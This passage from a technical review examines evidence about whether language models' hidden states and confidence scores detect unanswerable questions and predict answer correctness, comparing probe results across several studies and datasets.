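Wagner measured the two properties side by side. Five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered a balanced sample of SelfAware questions, 300 for four of the models and 240 for Qwen2.5 3B. The models answered in a few words, always choosing the most probable next token. From each run Wagner took two measures of answer-confidence: the mean log-probability of the answer and the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many first tokens. Wagner also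 recorded the model's activations (its hidden state) at the last token of the prompt.

Each logistic regression then predicted either correctness or answerability from either the confidence measures or the hidden state. The table gives the AUROC of each regression on held-out questions.

| Predicting | From | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
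| Correctness | Answer-confidence | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Answerability | Answer-confidence | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | Hidden state | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Answerability | Hidden state | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly in every model, while answer-confidence barely separated them in any. The hidden-state figures overstate how well the probe detects answerability, since a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. The correctness figures are uncertain because each model got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, or roughly 36 to 63 questions, and about half of those were used to fit the regressions. For Gemma 2 2B, the 95% interval around the hidden-state figure for correctness runs from 0.49 to 0.76, which includes chance.

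Prompting the models directly gave mixed results. Prompted P(IK) separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 on the three Qwen models. Gemma's average P(IK) was 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones. Prompted P(True) ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. Prompted P(IK) is a correctness predictor, so one correctness predictor flags unanswerable questions in some models on this benchmark. Model size does not explain the differences, since the smallest model did best and the largest did worst.

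### The L shape

Wagner also compared the average scores of questions answered correctly, questions answered incorrectly and unanswerable questions. The table shows the gaps between these averages in standardised units. The third column of numbers is the sum of the first two.

| Model | Confidence: right − wrong | Confidence: wrong − unanswerable | Confidence: right − unanswerable | Answerability probe: right − wrong | Answerability probe: wrong − unanswerable |
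|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.93 | −0.32 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.03 | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 | −0.16 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 1.77 |

Confidence separates correctly answered questions from wrongly answered and unanswerable ones, but hardly separates those two groups from each other. The answerability probe gives correctly and wrongly answered questions similar scores, and unanswerable questions very different ones. Plotting each group's average confidence against its average answerability score therefore gives an L shape, with the wrongly answered questions at the corner.

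Wagner takes this as evidence for two axes, and it is. But the confidence columns also match what the shared-signal account predicts for a correctness predictor: unanswerable questions score about as low as questions the model gets wrong. The weak AUROC for answerability follows largely from that. If a share π of the answerable questions got right answers, then for any score

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answerable vs unanswerable}} = \pi\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right vs unanswerable}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong vs unanswerable}}$$

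For Gemma 2 2B, π is 0.28. If a score cannot distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions, the AUROC for that comparison is 0.5, and even perfect separation of right answers from unanswerable questions would give an overall AUROC of only 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64. For Llama 3.1 8B, with π at 0.42, the ceiling is 0.71. Against these ceilings, the observed 0.56 and 0.67 look less like a complete failure to detect unanswerable questions. A low figure here means that answer-confidence does not separate the two kinds of failure, not that it would approve most unanswerable questions.

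The answerability probe is the main problem for the shared-signal account. It groups wrong answers with right ones and separates unanswerable questions from both, which no probe could do if the model's internal state held only an estimate of whether its answer would be right. The claim that there is just one signal therefore looks wrong, unless the probe mostly detects wording. The weaker claim, that a correctness predictor gives unanswerable questions low scores, still holds for answer-confidence on SelfAware.

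It may not hold elsewhere. In another test on Gemma 2 2B, answer-confidence separated questions about invented countries from questions about prominent real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, but was at or near chance on the false premises in CREPE. Given the familiarity example, we would expect it to do better on the invented countries.

### A control for the labels

The answerability probe could group right and wrong answers together simply because both were labeled "answerable" in training. Wagner checked this by fitting a new direction to right answers and unanswerable questions only. If the new direction measured the chance of a right answer, questions the model got wrong should land near the unanswerable ones.

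Along the new direction, wrongly answered questions were closer to correctly answered questions than to unanswerable ones. On a scale where the average for unanswerable questions is 0 and the average for correctly answered questions is 1, they fell between 0.71 and 0.85. The direction ranked wrongly answered questions above unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in every model, but it separated right from wrong answers much less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70.

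The control rules out the labels as the cause, but it doesn't rule out wording. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions are phrased differently, and a probe that detected only this difference would also group right and wrong answers together.

The position of the wrong answers also falls as model size increases, from 0.85 in the 2B model to 0.84, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.71 in the 14B model. The direction that separates right answers from unanswerable questions seems to carry more information about correctness in larger models. The two signals may therefore overlap more in the far larger models now in use, although five small models are a poor basis for extrapolation.

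### Uncertainty and error among answerable questions

A model can also be unsure but right, or confident but wrong, when every question has an answer. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for separate features for uncertainty and error in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty by the entropy over the four options. They kept the quarter of questions where the model was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain, then split each by whether the model was right.

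A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. In Llama, 700 features met only the first test, 255 met only the second, and 102 met both. Switching off a single uncertainty feature could cut accuracy by as much as ten percentage points, while switching off incorrectness features had almost no effect.

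Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. Three of the features that met both tests, all from one layer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.81 that entropy alone achieves. The pure incorrectness features were near chance. These results suggest that the features that best predicted errors in these models were also signs of uncertainty, and that confident errors were hard to detect from the models' features. If a model confidently accepts a false premise, a correctness predictor built on such features would probably miss the error.

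That step is an inference, since every MMLU question has a correct option. The categories are also unstable. When the researchers split the questions at the median instead of using the outer quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the rest became mixed. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 may be chance findings.

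Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, score a question before the model writes any answer. Their full method, Internal Confidence, needs no training. It computes a score much like prompted P(IK) at many layers and token positions and averages them, with most weight on the last layer and the last tokens. Its AUROC, averaged over trivia, science and mathematics questions, was 0.60 to 0.67 for three models.

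Chen and colleagues call a question "non-answerable" if the model's most probable answer to it is wrong, and they study only questions with clear-cut answers. Internal Confidence is therefore a correctness predictor, and its results do not show that models detect questions without answers. Wagner cites this work as separating whether an answer is right from whether a question is answerable, but uses "answerable" in a different sense.

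One of their additional tests does bear on false premises. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The simple version of the score, read at the last layer and token, had an AUROC of 0.40 on Phi-3 3.8B and 0.43 on Llama 3.1 8B. Both are below 0.5, so the models tended to give a higher probability of "yes" to the questions they went on to get wrong. Internal Confidence reached 0.56 on Phi-3 after the researchers used 100 TruthfulQA questions to choose where in the model to centre it. These questions have true answers, but like many false-premise questions they readily suggest a plausible falsehood, so a score that rises when an answer comes easily can be higher for wrong answers.

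### The combination nobody has isolated

The direct test would train a hidden-state probe only on right and wrong answers, then use it to score unanswerable questions. Wagner collected all the data needed for this test but does not report the test. The paper's correctness probe scores only answerable questions, and its answerability probes were all trained on data that included unanswerable questions.

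The published geometry does not settle the result either. Let p be the position of the wrong answers on the line from the unanswerable average (0) to the right-answer average (1), as in the label control. Let L be the distance from the unanswerable average to the right-answer average, and D the distance from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average. A difference-of-means correctness probe would then place unanswerable questions, on a scale where wrong answers average 0 and right answers average 1, at

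$$s = 1 - (1-p)\,\frac{L^2}{D^2}$$

Take p = 0.8, which is typical of the five models. If L equals D, s is 0.8, and unanswerable questions score almost as high as right answers. If L is twice D, s is 0.2, close to the wrong answers, and if L is three times D, s is −0.8, far below the wrong answers. Wagner does not report these distances, and the formula is only a guide, because the control used logistic regression. Hidden states separate unanswerable from answerable questions more cleanly than wrong from right answers, which suggests that L is larger than D and that the scores on SelfAware would be low. But AUROC depends on the spread within each group as well as the distance between their averages.

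*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the direct test. It trained systems on TriviaQA to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then ran them unchanged on SelfAware's 3,369 questions. It counted every unanswerable question as one the model gets wrong, so neither the AUROC nor the rate of correct "no" predictions separates unanswerable questions from ordinary errors.

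A predictor could score fairly well on the merged measure while failing on unanswerable questions. Suppose a model gets 40% of SelfAware's answerable questions right. Unanswerable questions would then make up about 42% of the "incorrect" group. If a predictor separated right answers from ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.85, but from unanswerable questions only at chance, its overall AUROC would still be 0.58 × 0.85 + 0.42 × 0.5, or about 0.70. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately would make this experiment the missing test of whether the predictor flags unanswerable questions.

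Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, ran a closely related test. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all ten samples and 1,000 that it answered wrongly in all ten. They fitted a sparse linear classifier to the contributions of individual neurons while the model was writing the key words of its answer. Each classifier used fewer than one neuron in a thousand. They then applied it, without retraining, to replies about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine with a made-up name. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50%, including for a comparison classifier built from the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

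| Model | Trivia | Invented names | Invented names, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

In five of the six models, a classifier trained on ordinary errors also caught fabrications about things that do not exist. This is good evidence for a shared signal on questions about nonexistent things, where the recall and familiarity accounts both predict one, but weaker evidence about correctness predictors in general. The classifier needs an answer as input, so it cannot screen questions in advance. The test also compared fabricated replies with faithful ones, and a faithful reply about a nonexistent medicine presumably admits ignorance. The classifier may therefore have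 been partly distinguishing assertions from admissions of ignorance, which would help explain why random neurons reached 81% on Mistral 7B.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the selected neurons and tested the effect on FalseQA. Amplifying them generally made the models accept more false premises, although the change was not steady in some models. It also made the models more likely to follow misleading context, give in to users who disputed correct answers, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply. If so, a readiness to answer contributes to both trivia errors and accepted false premises, but this does not show that the model detects a missing answer in either case.

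A direct test would use the same correctness direction to score questions about invented names and questions with false premises about famous people. Both should score low if the signal is shared, but only the questions about invented names should if the direction tracks familiarity. The test would need little training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 trivia questions were enough to fit a correctness direction that performed robustly, and that about 2,560 matched the result from their full training set of more than 48,000.

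## The case for several signals that differ by cause

A third view is that models have no general signal for the absence of an answer, which both earlier views treat as one property. A math problem with a missing quantity, a passage that omits the answer and a question about the year 2050 are unanswerable for different reasons. A model might detect each of these reasons separately, or only some of them. A correctness predictor could then flag one kind of unanswerable question and miss another.

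Researchers test this view by training a probe on one kind of unanswerable question and applying it to another kind without retraining. Most of the probes below are therefore trained to detect whether a question is answerable rather than to predict whether the model's answer is correct. They are relevant because a correctness predictor can only use signals that the model contains.

### Passages that lack the answer

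*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman et al., 2023) found that a model's activations can indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. The study tested three models, with 11, 20 and 30 billion parameters, on questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Each question came with a passage that might not contain the answer.

With a plain prompt, the models seldom abstained. The researchers counted each abstention as a prediction that the question was unanswerable and computed F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 100 is perfect. The models scored 37 to 46 on SQuAD 2.0 and 6 to 22 on Natural Questions and MuSiQue. The researchers also fitted a linear classifier to the last layer's activations at the first word of the reply, for which 800 questions were enough. With the same plain prompt, the classifier scored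 83 to 90 on SQuAD 2.0, 86 to 87 on Natural Questions and 76 to 78 on MuSiQue.

The classifier's score on Natural Questions is weaker evidence than it appears, because about 69% of the test questions are unanswerable and labeling every question unanswerable would score 82. Doing the same would score only 67 on SQuAD 2.0 and 57 on MuSiQue, so the classifier can clearly distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions to some extent on those two datasets.

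The models also seem to use this information. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased the linear trace of answerability from one model's activations at the start of its reply, its F1 for abstaining on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The erasure also affected answerable questions, where exact-match accuracy fell from 87.1% to 82.0%.

Later work finds similar gaps between activations and behaviour. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often answer such questions, even though a single direction in the activations separated the unanswerable ones from the answerable ones in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. *Abstention Geometry* describes a model whose activations distinguished unanswerable from answerable questions with a balanced accuracy of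 97.4%, but which correctly abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

Slobodkin and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one of their three datasets kept much of its accuracy on the others, and inferred that there is an abstract signal for answerability. But in all three datasets, the questions are unanswerable because a passage lacks the needed information, so the classifier transferred only within one cause of unanswerability.

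### Choosing a direction by its effect

A probe can separate its training questions by an incidental difference that is absent in other data. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tried to avoid this by choosing a direction that changes the model's behavior. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the three passage datasets above and a fourth, RepLiQA, whose documents were written for the dataset and do not appear on the web.

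They first computed a difference-of-means direction, pointing towards unanswerable questions, at every layer and at each token position between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. This gave them a large set of candidates. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer, so the probability of that word's first token, "un", measures the model's inclination to abstain. The researchers added each candidate to the activations on K validation questions and computed the average log-odds of that token:

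$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here p_i is the probability of "un" on question i after the addition. The chosen candidate is the one with the highest ψ, which in every case came from near the middle of the model. The threshold for flagging a question is the one that comes closest to flagging every unanswerable validation question and no answerable ones.

The chosen direction strongly controls how often the models abstain, but adding it does not make them better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. At the largest positive strength tested, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At the largest negative strength, those rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%.

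The selection rule favours directions that lead to declining, and Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the possibility that separate detectors activate the same "can't answer" features. A direction near those shared features could transfer across causes even if the model detects each cause separately, so transfer alone wouldn't show that the model uses a single signal. Such a direction would still be useful to someone who only wants a detector.

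### Transfer and the threshold

On the dataset that supplied its training questions, the direction caught 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than the 86% to 87% that a logistic-regression classifier caught. On other datasets, the classifier's recall fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

A detector that flags every question has perfect recall, so recall alone can be misleading, as the full results for Llama 3 8B show. The table gives the percentage of questions that the direction flagged as unanswerable, before and after Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using validation questions from the new dataset.

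| Direction from → tested on | Unanswerable flagged, old threshold | Answerable flagged, old threshold | Unanswerable flagged, reset | Answerable flagged, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 → RepLiQA | 90.5 | 7.1 | 92.0 | 9.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 → MuSiQue | 97.9 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
| MuSiQue → SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5 | 0.4 | 78.1 | 13.0 |
| Natural Questions → MuSiQue | 96.0 | 71.8 | 95.8 | 70.7 |

With their old thresholds, the SQuAD direction flagged nearly every question in MuSiQue, and the MuSiQue direction flagged almost none in SQuAD. Resetting the thresholds mostly fixed both problems, so the directions had already ranked the questions fairly well. Resetting hardly changed the results for the last pair. Across all pairs, it brought performance to within 2.6% of that achieved by directions derived from the test dataset itself.

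The directions also carried over to SelfAware, whose questions come without a passage. F1 was 46 to 57 before the threshold was reset, depending on which passage dataset the direction came from, and 71 to 79 afterwards. (The result for the false premises in CREPE was much weaker.) SelfAware's wording reveals many of its labels, but the directions came from other datasets, so they were not fitted to that wording specifically. The SelfAware result is the best evidence against a strict version of the several-signals view, since a direction found from incomplete passages also ranks questions that no passage could settle.

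It is weaker evidence that one detector would work in deployment, because resetting the threshold takes labelled answerable and unanswerable questions from the new source. Developers can collect these for a product that always reads the same kind of document. A general chatbot receives a mix of all kinds of questions, and would have to identify each question's kind before applying the right threshold. The wrong threshold can cause many errors that AUROC would not show, since it doesn't depend on a threshold. Llama would have answered 81.5% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions with the threshold set on MuSiQue, and declined 83.6% of MuSiQue's answerable questions with the threshold set on SQuAD.

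Some of the remaining errors come from mislabeled questions in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions and found that 26 had wrong labels. One asked where the ileum is located and was labeled "unanswerable", although the passage explains that the ileum is the last part of the small intestine.

### Different features for different datasets

If a model had one general feature for answerability, a search on one dataset should find it and the feature should work on the rest. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ran this search on Gemma 2, using sparse autoencoders like those in Ferrando and colleagues' work on familiar names. They looked for single features that predicted answerability on 2,000 SQuAD questions, then tested the best ones on four other datasets:

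- IDK pairs very short passages with questions, such as where an arrest took place when the passage mentions only the arrest.
- BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and its unanswerable items combine a question with the passage from a similar item.
- Equation gives values for some variables and asks for an expression that may contain another variable.
- Celebrity asks the age of a person in an article, who is either a well-known actor or an invented name.

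On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80% of the time and an ordinary linear probe about 90%. Results on the other datasets were uneven. In the later of the two layers tested, several features and the probe did well on Equation. A few of the top features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on Celebrity, where the probe did badly. The top features did poorly on BoolQ. The probe's performance on new datasets also varied considerably with the sample of SQuAD questions used to fit it.

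Every dataset had good features, with accuracies above 80%, but they were often not the ones that the SQuAD search had found. We would expect this if different causes had different signals. Celebrity looks like a test of familiarity, and Ferrando and colleagues found features for familiarity.

Still, a sparse autoencoder can split one concept among many features because of how it was trained, so finding different best features does not establish that the model itself uses different signals. Heindrich and colleagues suggest such splitting as one explanation for their results. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets.

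### Three causes in one matrix

The most systematic test, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), varies the cause of unanswerability, using two datasets for each of three causes: incomplete math problems (SUM and UMWP), incomplete passages (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue) and known-unknown questions (SelfAware and KUQ). The researchers kept only the KUQ questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals. Each dataset supplied 600 questions, half of them unanswerable, except SUM, which supplied 568.

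The study used six recent open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, it fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, then tested the probe without retraining on the other five datasets. Within a single dataset, the probes worked well, with average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98.

Probes also transferred well between datasets with the same cause of unanswerability. Across all six models and both directions of transfer, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between the two math sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage sets. Wording is unlikely to explain this, because many questions, such as those in SUM and MuSiQue, come in closely matched pairs.

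Transfer from known-unknown questions (KUQ) to math was much worse than transfer between the passage sets, as the table shows. The two KUQ columns differ only in the layer that supplied the activations. The researchers used one layer per model, picked for its average performance within each dataset. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to the original four datasets changed the chosen layer in three models.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 → MuSiQue | MuSiQue → SQuAD 2.0 | SelfAware → SUM | KUQ → SUM, six-dataset layer | KUQ → SUM, four-dataset layer |
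|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A probe trained on SelfAware has an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware but is close to chance on SUM in every model. Taken alone, these results look like strong support for separate signals.

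Transfer between math and passage datasets falls in between and depends heavily on the layer. At the four-dataset layer, AUROCs between the math sets and SQuAD 2.0 were 0.66 to 0.94. At the six-dataset layer, the math sets had AUROCs of 0.38 to 0.94 with SQuAD 2.0 and 0.17 to 0.90 with MuSiQue. Both of these ranges extend below 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance.

Kamiński and colleagues found a more severe form of the threshold problem seen in Lavi and colleagues' work. They trained and calibrated a probe on questions for all the causes but one, then used it to decide when a model should decline questions for the remaining cause. The two models they analysed in detail declined 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the SQuAD questions, although half of each set was unanswerable. The probe still ranked questions within a dataset better than chance in seven of eight cases.

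### The decision rule

Before the first transfer run, Kamiński and colleagues set a criterion for "dissociation", meaning that the datasets do not share one signal. The average AUROC across datasets had to be either 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. They recorded this rule in their own files, not with a third party, twelve minutes before the first result.

Four of the six models met the rule on the original four datasets. Two of them, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B, were borderline, and resampling the data gave the same verdict in 93% and 87% of runs, respectively. When the researchers instead chose the layer separately for each training dataset, all six models met it.

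The rule is easier to meet than the word "dissociation" suggests. With a within-dataset average of 0.97, a cross-dataset average of 0.77 is low enough to meet it, even though a probe with an AUROC of 0.77 is still useful. The rule also relies on an average over the whole matrix, so it cannot show which cause differs from the others.

Another of their experiments suggests that the signal is partly shared across causes. They trained a probe on all causes but one and tested it on the remaining cause. For Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC was 0.78 on math, 0.94 on passages and 0.81 on known-unknown questions. For Ministral 3 8B, it was 0.67, 0.87 and 0.68. These are upper bounds, because the researchers reported the layer that worked best on the held-out cause.

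### Why the known-unknown result is unresolved

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that signals transfer within a cause, but decline to claim that known-unknown questions have their own signal, for two reasons. First, three of the six models exceed 0.65, the researchers' cut-off for weak transfer, on KUQ at the four-dataset layer. Second, both known-unknown datasets take their answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so a probe can succeed by recognising the source. When the researchers removed what the words alone could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three models. The geometric evidence for a separate direction also weakened under controls.

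A simplified calculation shows how a difference in source could hide a shared signal. Suppose the activations have one direction for "no answer", shared by all causes, and another at right angles to it for the style of the question. SUM's two classes differ only along the first. SelfAware's differ along both, and the difference in style is k times as large. A difference-of-means probe fitted to SelfAware then gives style k times as much weight as the shared signal. On SUM, where style has nothing to do with the label, that part of the score is noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each direction, and the shared signal separates SUM's classes by 2σ, the AUROC on SUM is

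$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+k^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 0 this gives 0.92, with k = 5 it gives 0.61, and with k = 10 it gives 0.56. The shared signal is equally strong in all three cases.

By the same reasoning, transfer should be lopsided. A probe fitted to closely matched pairs relies mainly on the shared signal, so it should work on SelfAware much better than a SelfAware probe works on SUM. Two results fit this prediction. Kamiński and colleagues found that math probes transferred best and known-unknown probes worst, and the directions that Lavi and colleagues took from passages ranked SelfAware questions reasonably well. Known-unknown questions could still have a partly separate signal, though. Testing for one would take a known-unknown dataset whose answerable questions closely match the unanswerable ones in wording and source.

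### Correctness may not be one signal either

The probes above all had unanswerable questions in their training data. A predictor trained on right and wrong answers may have a similar problem even on answerable questions. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, fitted a separate correctness probe for each of 16 datasets at every layer of nine models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets covered trivia, science, common sense, math and code. On TriviaQA, the best layer predicted correctness with 69% to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

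A probe trained on one dataset usually fell to near-random accuracy on the others, and the probe directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other. The exceptions were between datasets on the same subject. Among three sets of math word problems, a probe trained on one often worked about as well on another as that dataset's own probe, and there was a similar pattern among sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several kinds of uncertainty, each useful for predicting correctness on particular tasks.

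Both parts of this evidence are weaker than they appear. Some of the failures Cohen and colleagues report could come from misplaced thresholds, as happened when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia direction to city questions. And directions fitted to limited data in a space with thousands of dimensions are often nearly at right angles, even when both reflect the same property.

Probes transferred better between datasets in instruction-tuned models and in a model trained to use a dedicated "I don't know" token. Model size had little effect on transfer. Most models that people talk to are instruction-tuned, so the results for base models probably overstate how fragmented the signals are in practice.

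All 16 datasets contain answerable questions, so the study did not test its probes on unanswerable ones. Its results still weaken the assumption behind a single shared signal. If a correctness probe fitted to trivia can fail on science questions, which have right answers, claiming that it works on questions about the future would require separate evidence.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested the opposite direction, using a probe trained to recognise ambiguity in 1,000 labelled questions to predict a model's errors. This probe improved on the researchers' base probe in 8 of 12 settings. Probes trained on artificial gaps in the model's knowledge, created by making the model forget material or by disrupting its activations, did so in 11. The researchers call ambiguity an ineffective substitute for missing knowledge, but the difference is only three settings, and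 an ambiguity signal unrelated to correctness would be unlikely to help in eight.

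## How much of the signal is only wording

Much of the evidence for all three views comes from SelfAware and KUQ, where probes may be responding to how the questions are phrased.

### Why the label matches the genre

Yin and colleagues took SelfAware's unanswerable questions from websites and its answerable ones from existing datasets: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. Amayuelas and colleagues used the same three datasets for KUQ's answerable questions, but gave crowdworkers a category and some examples and had them write the unanswerable ones.

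Both teams picked the answerable questions with SimCSE, a model that measures how close two sentences are in meaning. This matches the questions by topic but not by style. One SelfAware question asks whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea. SimCSE can match it with a trivia question about space, but trivia questions don't ask what you would rather do. Words like "rather" and "will" therefore help predict the label.

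### What the words alone predict

A surface baseline measures how far this goes. It is a classifier that counts the words in the text and sees no model activations.

| Dataset | AUROC from words alone | How the two classes differ |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 0.87 (Wagner), 0.94 (Kamiński and colleagues) | Different sources |
| KUQ | 0.94 | Different sources |
| CREPE | 0.59 | Same forum, with or without a false presupposition |
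| MuSiQue | 0.48 | Same question, one passage replaced |
| SUM | 0.24 | Same problem, lightly edited |

The CREPE figure is from Wagner, and the last two are from Kamiński and colleagues, who also measured KUQ. The two SelfAware figures come from different samples and different ways of counting words.

Kamiński and colleagues found that a word classifier trained on either SelfAware or KUQ reaches 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe that transfers between these two datasets may therefore have learned only their shared style.

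The 0.24 on SUM is well below the roughly 0.5 expected from a useless classifier, probably because the two versions of a problem often end up on opposite sides of the train/test split. The classifier was then trained on almost the same words with the opposite label, so it tends to predict the wrong one.

A high word-only baseline shows that wording could explain a probe's score, but it doesn't show that the probe relies on wording. Wagner's hidden-state AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware could reflect answerability, style or both. CREPE is more informative because both classes come from the same forum. On CREPE, Wagner's hidden-state classifiers reached 0.69 to 0.73 and difference-of-means directions 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 for words alone. Some signal remains beyond wording, but it is far from perfect. Wording may not account for the whole drop from SelfAware to CREPE, since false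 presuppositions could be harder to detect than questions about the future, and some of CREPE's labels are debatable.

Like vocabulary, length can be a surface cue. Du and Hu found that length alone almost perfectly identified the unanswerable questions in one set of school math problems. In a subset where length carried no information, their direction for impossible questions still had an AUROC of 0.80.

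### Why edited pairs are a better test

One problem that Shi and colleagues made unanswerable comes from a competition. In the original version, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, and the full list runs from 1 to 69.

The edited version leaves out "beginning with 1". The erased number could still be 7, but it could also be 37 if the integers run from 27 to 44. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

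The two versions share a topic, a style and nearly all their words, so a probe that detects only genre would give them about the same score. The simplified model of activations used earlier, h(q) = f(q)u + a(q)v + r(q), shows why this helps. Let q be the answerable version and q′ the edited one. Familiarity f is the same for both, so

$$h(q) - h(q') = v + \big(r(q) - r(q')\big)$$

Style is part of r. A small edit changes r only a little, and averaging over many pairs cancels changes with no consistent direction. When the two classes come from different sources, the difference in style is consistent, so it stays in the average.

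Edited pairs are a poor test if the edits leave a consistent trace in the wording. One SUM edit turned a question about the angle between a clock's hands into a statement that they form an angle, followed by "What is the previous angle?" A probe could detect the clumsy phrasing, and the question arguably still has an answer. The MuSiQue pairs avoid this problem because both versions contain the same question. Kamiński and colleagues replaced only the passage holding a needed fact with a similar passage that lacks the answer.

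On the math and passage datasets, the probes' AUROC is 0.44 to 0.72 higher than the word classifier's. This gap is the best evidence that the activations carry information about answerability beyond vocabulary.

Pairs for questions about the world are rarer. Du (2026) wrote ten for *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, including "currency of Japan" with "currency of Atlantis" and "capital of France" with "capital of France in 2050". Du scored each question by the distance between its activations and the average for answerable questions of the same form, which required no unanswerable examples. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.84 across three models on 50 math pairs, but on the ten factual pairs the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions did not differ significantly in any model.

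In all three models, the unanswerable factual questions were further from the average than the answerable ones, by 0.44 to 0.76 standard deviations. If the distances are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70. Ten pairs are too few to reliably distinguish an effect of that size from chance, although Du argues that the sample was large enough and concludes that factual questions produce no reliable signal.

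### Removing what the words predict

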